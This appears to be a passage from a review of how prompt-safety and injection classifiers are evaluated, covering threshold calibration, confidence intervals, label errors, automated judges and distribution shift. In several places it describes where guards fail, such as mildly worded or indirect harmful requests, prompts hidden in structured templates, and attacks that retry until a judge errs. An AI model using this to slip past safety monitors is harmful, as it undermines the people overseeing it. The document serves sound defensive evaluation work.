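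This judge has no threshold to adjust, so the fair comparison is to set the probe's threshold to match the judge's false-positive rate. At that rate, about 3.5%, the probe caught 68% of the hidden injections, compared with 46% for the judge with examples. Chennabasappa and colleagues instead set each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced an AI agent's performance on its legitimate tasks by 3%, then compared how many attacks still succeeded. They needed detectors with adjustable thresholds, so they chose competitors with public weights.

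### Setting the threshold and keeping it

To set a threshold for a target false-positive rate $\alpha$, the evaluator scores a set of benign prompts $C$, called the calibration set, and picks the score that only a share $\alpha$ of them exceed:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

Here $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the benign scores, so a 1% target uses the 99th percentile. The evaluator then freezes the threshold and measures both error rates on prompts that weren't used to set it. Calibrating a threshold this way doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities.

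If the evaluator sets the threshold on the test prompts, the false-positive rate will match the target, but the test can't show whether the threshold would work on other prompts. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds this way and acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. Their comparison is still informative because every detector had the same advantage. But PromptShield's 94.8% recall was measured with a threshold fitted to the test prompts, and an operator would have to choose one before seeing the traffic.

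Even a threshold set on separate data can produce too many false positives when the traffic changes. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's actual rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it read. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. The small calibration set doesn't explain the gap, because thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat produced fewer false positives.

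Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but lowered its recall. On Llama 2, average recall over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% recall came with a false-positive rate of 23.6% on ToxicChat, so quoting it alongside the 5% target would have greatly overstated the detector's performance.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, tested a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate calibration examples. On new legitimate examples with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for another. For the first model, this stricter threshold also cut the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to one. Fomin found that the best threshold for the same kind of probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

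A threshold can also fail when the prompts stay the same but the protected model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the models the probes read with related or newer versions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. When Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 replaced v0.1, the probe flagged too few prompts, and its recall fell from 74% to 37%.

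AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these comparisons. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged while pushing many benign prompts over the threshold. An operator who monitors only AUROC would miss this. The operator can fix it with little work by running stored benign prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. Shire and Kim did this in the nine comparisons of their first phase and brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target without new labels.

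### When the operating point is unknown

The best argument for AUROC is that a developer may not know how a classifier will be used. One operator might block every flagged prompt and need a false-positive rate of 0.05%, while another might use the same classifier as the first stage of a cascade and accept 10%. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate suits neither operator. Flores and colleagues likewise argue that evaluators rely too much on fixed thresholds when the threshold that will be used in practice is uncertain.

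But they don't recommend AUROC for classifiers that judge each case separately. They match it to decisions where only a limited, unknown number of cases can be acted on, such as allocating intensive-care beds. Choosing which flags a small team should review is a similar problem. Drawing on a 2009 result by Hand, they show that for calibrated scores, AUROC averages the cost of errors over thresholds taken from the classifier's own scores. The relative cost of a miss and a false alarm then depends on the classifier, when it should depend on the harm each error does.

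For separate decisions, Flores and colleagues prefer to average the cost of errors over a range of plausible cost ratios. At a single ratio, they use net benefit, which in the notation of the previous section is

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi r - (1-\pi) f \times \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}$$

This ranks classifiers in the same order as expected cost. An evaluator who wants to cover every ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is can use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with harmful counted as 1 and benign as 0. But the Brier score gives half its weight to cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss. If an operator thinks a miss is between 100 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant probability thresholds lie between about 0.1% and 1% and get less than 1% of the weight. Flores and colleagues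 therefore developed a version that averages only over a chosen range of thresholds.

That version suits an operator who knows the base rate and has calibrated scores. Their analysis assumes that the base rate is the same in testing and in use, which is rarely true of harmful prompts, and many guards don't produce reliable probabilities. Recall at several false-positive rates, such as 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.05%, doesn't require a constant base rate or calibrated scores, and it covers operators with different needs. It should be the main result, with the actual false-positive rate on real users' prompts reported beside each target. The thresholds should be set on separate data. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend much the same, with recall broken down by attack family and AUROC as a secondary measure. F1 can be included for comparison with older papers if the evaluator states the share of harmful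 prompts in the test set.

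## How far can the measured numbers be trusted?

An evaluator who reports 95% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has estimated both figures from a sample of labeled prompts. Another sample would have given somewhat different figures, and some of the labels are probably wrong. After deployment, the figures are harder to check because nobody labels the prompts the classifier lets through.

### How many prompts a test needs

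Suppose a classifier catches a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ harmful prompts. The usual 95% confidence interval for its recall is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh harmful prompts and computed a 95% confidence interval for recall each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. When measured recall is 95%, the interval extends 3.5 points either way with 145 harmful prompts and 1.4 points with 1,000. Halving this margin takes four times as many prompts.

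The formula works badly on small test sets, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed with simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a classifier that catches 20 prompts out of 20, it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with $z = 1.96$ is

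$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for a score of 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. For 138 out of 145, it runs from 90.4% to 97.6%, while the usual normal approximation gives 91.7% to 98.7%.

Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent, and jailbreak test sets often break that assumption by wrapping the same requests in many ways. If an evaluator makes $n$ prompts by wrapping each request $m$ times, and results for the same request have a correlation of $\rho$, the set is worth only about

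$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With 50 requests, 20 wrappings of each and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 149, and the margin goes back up to 3.5 points.

Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts can narrow the margin of error on the difference between them. Suppose one catches 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the other catches 930. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 2-point difference has a margin of 2.1 points and could be chance. But if both classifiers caught the same 920 prompts, they disagree on only 40, of which the first caught 30 and the second caught 10. The margin is then 1.2 points, and the first classifier is very probably better. Evaluators can only do this calculation if they keep each classifier's result for every prompt.

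Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a much larger sample. If the true rate is $f$, the chance that a classifier flags none of $n$ benign prompts is $(1-f)^n$. This chance is 5% when $f \approx 3/n$, so an evaluator who sees no flags in $n$ prompts can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 benign prompts with none flagged, or about 4,700 if the classifier flags one. Classifier A would need a rate below 0.01% for 90% of its flags to be correct when one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and showing that takes about 30,000 benign prompts with none flagged.

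### Thresholds that rest on one or two prompts

A small benign set also makes the threshold unreliable, which makes recall unreliable too. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, had this problem when they tested text guards on instructions to robot models, which need an outside check because they output only actions and can't refuse. The instructions were ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, with an added harmful reason that was implied, stated as fact or announced bluntly. With thresholds set on chat prompts, three guards flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt instructions but at most 6% of the implied ones.

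Thresholds chosen for chat may not suit robot instructions, so Karne and Balaji reset them using 71 benign robot instructions, allowing each guard to flag one. The nominal false-positive rate was 1.4%, but a threshold chosen this way could flag as many as 7.6% of new benign instructions, because it depends on the one or two that happened to score highest. Karne and Balaji therefore resampled both the benign and the harmful instructions for their confidence intervals, and repeated the analysis with looser thresholds. The table shows how often one robot model completed the harmful task without a flag.

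| Guard and wording | 1 of 71 benign flagged (95% interval) | 2 of 71 | 7 of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, implied | 75% (55–87%) | 70% | 62% |
| WildGuard, implied | 58% (25–75%) | 50% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard, implied | 90% (44–98%) | 61% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard, stated as fact | 85% (5–98%) | 19% | 0% |

Allowing Qwen3Guard a second false alarm cut the last figure from 85% to 19%, so an operator can learn almost nothing from the 85% alone. The result for implied harm is more reliable, since at least half of those runs got past every guard at both of the stricter settings, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the guards. Karne and Balaji would have hidden most of this uncertainty if they had resampled only the harmful instructions.

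### When labels are wrong or disputed

More prompts don't help if the labels are wrong. Some disagreements over labels come from differences in policy, but people applying the same guidelines also disagree. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset. The new labels differed from the old for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

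That isn't the error rate of WildGuardMix. Ferrao and colleagues deliberately picked prompts that a set of classifiers found borderline, and the students disagreed with each other nearly as often as with the original labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

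If each student labels about half the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means two students agree on about 78% of the prompts. A classifier that scores 95% on prompts like these has probably learned one group's labelling habits.

Annotators agree more on some material. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.786 for three people labelling replies to attacks under one published policy, although those replies were not chosen for being borderline. Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset.

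The effect on recall is easy to calculate. If a share $e$ of the prompts labelled harmful are really benign, and the classifier flags a share $f_e$ of those, then

$$\text{measured recall} = (1-e)\,r + e\,f_e$$

If 5% of the prompts labelled harmful are actually benign, and Classifier A flags 2% of those, its true recall of 90% would be measured as 85.6%. A perfect classifier's recall would be measured as 95%.

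Labeling errors can greatly inflate a low false-positive rate. If a classifier has 90% recall and a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 50 of 10,000 prompts labeled benign are actually harmful, it will flag about 10 benign prompts and 45 harmful ones. Its measured false-positive rate will then be 0.55%, more than five times the true rate. This is easy to fix, since someone can read all 55 flagged prompts and correct the labels.

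The problem is worse when the evaluator uses those 10,000 prompts to set the threshold. A target false positive rate of 0.1% allows ten flags. If the 50 harmful prompts have the highest scores, the threshold will catch only ten of them, or 20%. Evaluators who use raw chat logs as benign data should read the highest-scoring prompts before they set a threshold.

Label errors can also inflate a classifier's measured recall when the labelling model misses the same kinds of harmful prompts as the classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 760 of 800 openly harmful prompts and 40 of 200 indirect ones, so its true recall is 80%. If the labelling model marks 150 of the indirect prompts as benign, and the classifier catches 10 of the remaining 50, its measured recall is 770 out of 850, or 91%.

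Developers who check labels often check only the cases their classifier got wrong. *GLiGuard* includes such an inspection and attributes a notable portion of the false positives to debatable labels. That may well be right, but correcting labels only where they disagree with the classifier can only improve its score. In a fair audit, reviewers also read a sample of the cases where the two agree, without seeing the label or the classifier's output.

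### Automated judges of replies

Attack success rates depend on different labels, which mark whether the model's reply was harmful. An automated judge usually assigns these labels, and it makes errors. On 596 replies that people had labelled by majority vote, one dedicated safety classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models acting as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

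A judge's count of harmful replies, divided by the true count, equals its recall divided by its precision. The dedicated classifier would therefore overstate the attack success rate by about 17%, and the worst chat model would count only 6% or 7% of the successes. These are errors in judging replies, so they don't give the error rates for prompt labels, but they do affect any measure that depends on which requests the model answered.

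Judges can do much worse on replies to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines 6,642 replies that one judge had marked as harmful, and people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. On a balanced selection from the same replies, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The sample is hard partly because some attacks try thousands of variations and keep whichever reply the judge rates as harmful. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, an attack that produces 100 independent harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

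An automated grader can also undercount successful attacks. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 replies, most of them chosen because the grader had been inconsistent or undecided. Measured against the annotator's labels, the grader had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69. Using the human labels raised measured attack success by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. Even where the grader had given the same verdict five times, the annotator agreed with it on only 63 of 80 replies.

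*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which removes false successes but doesn't restore the ones the judge missed. Where both figures are known,

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{judge's precision}}{\text{judge's recall}}$$

For the dedicated classifier, a reported 20% becomes 17%. Precision depends on how common harmful replies are, so evaluators need to measure it on a random sample of replies from the same attack and model. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed, because evaluators can't estimate recall without them.

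### Estimating recall in live traffic

Labelling a sample of flagged prompts gives an estimate of precision in deployment, but not of recall. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) faced the same problem in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, which concerns an EU law that requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. They interpret "accuracy" as precision and recall.

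Suppose Classifier A sees a million prompts and flags 20,880, of which reviewers confirm 900 as harmful. The other 979,120 prompts pass. An auditor labels a random 10,000 of those and finds one harmful prompt, which suggests about 98 misses in all:

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{900}{900 + 979{,}120 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000}} \approx 90\%$$

If the auditor labels 10,000 prompts and finds one that the classifier missed, the 95% range is about 2 to 546 for total misses and 62% to 99.7% for recall. That range is too wide to tell an excellent classifier from a mediocre one.

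If 100 harmful prompts had passed, the auditor would have had a 36% chance of finding none of them and estimating recall at 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warned of this problem in searches of legal documents and pointed out that people who audit their own work have an incentive to take small samples. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, the auditor would have to label about 480,000 of the unflagged prompts.

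Stratified sampling makes better use of the labels. The auditor divides the unflagged prompts into groups by score, samples some groups more heavily, and scales each group's finds up to its full size. If group $s$ has $N_s$ prompts, and the auditor labels $n_s$ of them and finds $k_s$ harmful, then

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_s N_s \frac{k_s}{n_s}$$

Suppose the 20,000 prompts just below the threshold contain 80 of the 100 misses. The auditor labels 2,000 of these and 8,000 of the remaining 959,120. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 99 to about 57. Purely random sampling would need roughly 31,000 labels, rather than 10,000, to reach the same precision. In simulations, Wei and colleagues found that the best version of the method reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. They recommend labelling a few prompts from every group first, then using the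 remaining labels in the groups where those first results vary most.

The improvement is mostly in the upper limit on recall. The auditor should find about eight harmful prompts near the threshold, which implies at least 35 misses and rules out a recall above about 96%. The auditor will probably find none among the 8,000 low-scoring prompts, but by the rule of three that still allows about 360 misses. If there were that many, plus the estimated 80 near the threshold, recall would be 67%.

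Those low-scoring misses may be the most important ones, because an attack that the classifier confidently scores as benign never comes near the threshold. Grouping the prompts by a different classifier's scores could help find them. Wei and colleagues explain that a poor choice of classifier makes the sampling less efficient but can't bias the estimate, because a person labels every sampled prompt.

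The labeller has to be very accurate, though. If they wrongly call one benign prompt in a thousand harmful, the random audit will contain about ten false misses alongside the single real one, and estimated recall will fall from 90% to 46%. A second reader should therefore check every apparent miss, which in this audit means about eleven prompts.

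## Why do high scores on familiar attacks fail to carry over to new ones?

Testing a classifier on different prompts can shift its measured recall by fifty points, while small samples and wrong labels can shift it by several. Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts used to build or test a classifier and those it later receives. One study measured its effect by writing new prompts, and another did so by keeping whole datasets out of training.

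### Newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public sources: 800 harmful prompts (mostly known jailbreaks) and 500 ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and Young labelled 135 as prompts to refuse and 10 as benign.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that evaluators should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise, and that published benchmark scores may be misleading.

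These figures are accuracies, which depend on each set's mix of benign and harmful prompts. Benign prompts make up 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores much better on the public set. The last two columns give recall, worked out from Young's totals to within a few points, for the nine guards with published results on both sets. These values are ranges because the paper doesn't report how many of the new set's 10 benign prompts each guard allowed.

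| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
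| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |

Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy on the new prompts, but its recall barely changed, as it missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in both sets. The three strongest guards did detect a smaller share of the new harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard's recall dropped by more than 50 points, far more than the margin of error of about 8 points that Young gives for a sample of 145.

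The size of the drop is a poor way to choose a guard, because a program that flags prompts at random does equally well on familiar and new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 caught about half the harmful prompts in both the familiar and new sets, and wrongly refused at least a quarter of the benign ones. In 11% of its responses, it began answering the prompt instead of classifying it. On the new prompts, a flag from Granite multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by about 2 at most. Qwen3Guard had the largest drop, but its flag multiplies those odds by at least 3 because it refuses only about 9% of benign prompts.

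### New prompts or subtle ones?

Most of the new prompts were also subtler than the public ones. Young set many of them in a plausible business or research context and avoided openly harmful words, so the two sets differ in difficulty as well as novelty.

The published error rates allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in scores is due to novelty alone. They cover 105 new prompts of five kinds, including the business and research settings, social pressure and borderline questions, and the guards got about 16 of these right on average. Across all 145 new prompts, the nine guards in the table averaged 53 right, which leaves about 37 correct answers among the other 40. Those 40 were ten direct requests for something dangerous, ten blunt attempts to override the guard's instructions, ten prompts about mental-health crises and ten benign prompts. The figure of 37 is only an estimate, because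 the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same guards. If it is close, the guards handled new prompts well when the aim was plain, and novelty alone explains little of the fall.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One borderline prompt asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another pleads for a late refund after a death in the family. Young's annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, but a guard trained on its developer's definition of harm could reasonably allow both prompts and be marked wrong for it.

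### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin treated existing datasets as new to the classifier instead of writing new prompts. The study combined 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts, and trained probes on language models' activations. Two datasets used the same setup, so Fomin merged them for testing, which left 17.

In ordinary cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Every test part then contains prompts from the same datasets as the training parts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing works differently:

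1. Remove every prompt that came from one dataset.
2. Train a classifier on the other 16.
3. Score the removed prompts with that classifier.
4. Put the dataset back, remove the next one and train again, until all 17 have had a turn.

The evaluator then pools the scores from all the rounds. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left whole datasets out of training. The chance that a random benign prompt outscores a random harmful one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models from three families, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

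Accuracy can be compared on each of the six datasets that have official test sets. The two columns use different samples from the same dataset, so small gaps between them mean little.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
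| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset (injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

False alarms rose along with misses. All the Enron emails are benign, so any that the probe flagged were false positives. It flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't.

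The average does not predict how well a probe will do on a particular new dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain requests for harmful content, but when each was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. It caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in tool results, while a probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. The result also depends on which datasets remain in the training data. When Fomin removed AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%, because the probe could no longer train on one while being tested on the other.

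### Recognising the source instead of the harm

In 11 of the 17 datasets, every prompt has the same label, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. In Mosscap, an extreme case, every prompt is an attack and comes with the same system message about a secret password. A classifier could get them all right by flagging that message, but it would then flag every legitimate prompt to a service with a similar one.

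A program that used only this shortcut, giving every prompt its dataset's more common label, would be right on about 90% of the prompts in the whole collection. The dataset is also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to identify it, and the classifier was right 96.6% of the time when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, ideally one for each concept. It was right 89.1% of the time when it used the raw activations behind the 0.912 result, whereas guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

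To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight after leaving out dataset $i$:

$$\text{retention}_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed them as shortcuts. The cutoff is arbitrary, and stricter or looser ones give from 7 to 28 shortcuts.

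Deleting the 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features made up for the missing ones. Seven attempted fixes also failed. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and training the probe so that a second classifier could not tell which dataset a prompt came from. The best gained 0.7 points.

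In the worst-performing method, which lost 1.75 points, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Performance rose by 21 points on one left-out dataset and fell by 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies harm, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other.

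Source shortcuts can't be the whole explanation in any case. Half the Jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so recognising that dataset gives no better than a coin flip on the label. The probe still reached 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from the same dataset, and it fell to 69.1% when it hadn't. It must have learned some difference between malicious and benign prompts within the dataset that didn't hold elsewhere. Across five of the mixed datasets, the average gap was 12.5 points. (The sixth is 95% malicious, so Fomin left it out of that figure.)

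### Test prompts in the training data

A simpler explanation is contamination, meaning that a guard's developers trained it on the prompts that evaluators later use to test it. If a share $o$ of the harmful test prompts were in the training data, then

$$\text{measured recall} = o\,r_{\text{seen}} + (1-o)\,r_{\text{new}}$$

where $r_{\text{seen}}$ is recall on the prompts from training and $r_{\text{new}}$ is recall on the rest. Young suspects contamination but accepts that the study can't prove it. The formula gives an idea of how much would be needed. Even if Qwen3Guard caught every prompt it had trained on, about 85% of the public harmful prompts would have to come from its training data to explain the whole fall. That is possible, since anyone can download them, but it would not explain why the guards coped with new prompts whose aim was plain.

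Guards' training data does sometimes overlap with test sets. Oblakov and colleagues audited their own guard's training data and found that it contained 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, a public test set, and at least 27.1% of the attacks in a Russian injection set. They also flagged Nemotron Safety 8B, one of the guards Young tested, because its training data overlaps with the Aegis 2.0 test data. Its F1 on Aegis 2.0 was 0.87, the highest of the 15 guards compared, but several others scored 0.86, so the overlap gave it no obvious advantage.

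Overlap has a limited effect on the Russian set too. Oblakov and colleagues' guard caught 99.9% of the attacks in Russian and 88% of the same attacks in English. If it caught every overlapping attack and 88% of the others, its recall in Russian would be 91%, so the measured overlap accounts for about 3 points of the 12-point gap. The true overlap may be larger, because the audit compared texts only within one language and would miss translated copies.

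Most audits similarly miss test examples that paraphrase the training data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which presents Tri-Guard, a guard for AI agents, found no sequences of ten or more words shared between its training and test data, but this rules out only copied passages.

A perfect score is a reason to suspect contamination, although an easy benchmark could also produce one. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an F1 of 1.000 for ProtectAI's detector on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and describes this as a sign of memorisation. *GuardNet*'s own classifier was nearly perfect on a test with some acknowledged leakage, but its AUROC was 0.747 on 200 unseen prompts.

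Copied attacks explain little of Fomin's gap. In an audit of the 18 datasets, 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, and all of these prompts were benign.

### Sentence patterns and alarming words

A classifier can also learn how harmful prompts are usually phrased. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probes trained on one harmful dataset and one benign one. Accuracy was above 98% on other prompts from the same two datasets, but recall ranged from 0% to 43% on AdvBench and HarmBench, which were new to the probes. A basic classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same-dataset tests, so a classifier can pass them using wording alone.

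The main experiment separated phrasing from content. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless and kept the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. Probes trained on the original dataset still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, and the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must account for most of the difference. One weakness is that GPT-4o was told to choose words resembling the originals, which can produce odd sentences.

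Alarming words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. In Karne's test of blunt and indirect wording, described earlier, monitors made the opposite error and often missed harmful prompts when the wording was mild.

These probes had unusually narrow training data, with at most 500 prompts from each of two datasets. Fomin used the same Llama model but trained on 16 datasets. Recall on AdvBench was 91%, compared with at most 42% for Wang, Wei and colleagues, and recall on HarmBench was 43%, compared with 29%. The methods also differ in other ways, but varied training data probably helps, more with some new datasets than with others.

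When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked the language models whether each prompt was safe, the models were right on at least 96% of the harmful prompts and nearly all the benign ones. The models could therefore make a distinction that the probes reading their activations missed. But AdvBench and HarmBench were both public before these models were released, so the models may have answered better because they had seen the prompts in training.

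### Telling the explanations apart

Scores would drop on new data under any of the four explanations, so the drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Testing each explanation requires changing one factor and keeping the rest fixed.

| Explanation | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts in training data | Write new prompts that match the old ones in topic, style and difficulty | Audits found overlap, but its effect on scores is mostly unmeasured |
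| Learned sentence patterns | Keep the phrasing and make the content harmless, then reword it | Probes flagged 63–92% of harmless prompts before rewording and at most 17% after |
| Source shortcuts | Leave out a dataset, or add prompts in its format with the opposite label | AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points, but deleting suspect features changed little |
| Explicit vocabulary | State the same harmful aim in milder words, and put alarming words in harmless prompts | Monitors missed many mildly worded requests and flagged harmless ones with alarming words |

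The cleanest way to explain Young's result would be to compare recall on four groups of harmful prompts: old and explicit, old and subtle, new and explicit, and new and subtle. If recall fell only on the new prompts, contamination would be the most likely cause. If it fell on the subtle prompts, both old and new, the guards would be relying on explicit wording. Young's data has plenty of old, explicit prompts and new, subtle ones, but only about twenty that are new and explicit, and the paper doesn't report recall on those separately.

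The remedy depends on the cause. A fresh test set corrects a score inflated by contamination, but it doesn't improve the classifier. If the classifier relies on phrasing or vocabulary, developers have to train it on different data, such as harmless prompts written in the style of attacks.

### Classifiers that held up

Some classifiers have done well on data they did not train on. Ahmed and colleagues trained theirs on harmful prompts from one source and tested it on harmful prompts from three others, including a set in Bengali. The best version caught 95.9% of them. But all the benign prompts, in both training and testing, came from a single source, so a classifier that learned to recognise that source and flagged everything else would also have done well.

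The same classifier caught all 60 prompts with machine-generated noise attached. It also caught all 100 encoded prompts, but the team had built a decoding step for these, and recall was 7% without it. It caught none of the 60 prompts that hid the request in a structured template. When the threshold was lowered from 0.25 to 0.03, it caught all 60, and Ahmed and colleagues report no false alarms at that setting among 2,000 benign prompts. That is hard to reconcile with their results at 0.25, where the reported precision implies about 120 false alarms on a benign test set of the same size.

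The evidence for Arbiter, the guard introduced in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, is stronger. A version trained on WildGuardMix caught 96.2% of the jailbreaks in a separate dataset, WildJailbreak, and flagged 7.6% of its benign prompts. The two datasets are closely related, with six authors in common, so this was a fairly mild test of transfer. The paper also reports results for three versions of Arbiter, each trained on a different dataset and tested on all three datasets. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

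| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 86%, 13% | 84%, 12% | 78%, 3% |
| WildGuardMix | 92%, 38% | 86%, 6% | 88%, 5% |
| ToxicChat | 74%, 13% | 64%, 7% | 90%, 2% |

The WildGuardMix version had higher recall on both unfamiliar datasets than on its own, but on Aegis 2.0 its false-positive rate rose from 6% to 38%. Similarly, Oblakov and colleagues' guard flagged many safe replies on the reserved test set but still caught 91% of the attacks, in line with earlier tests. An evaluator who checked only recall would have concluded that both guards transferred well.

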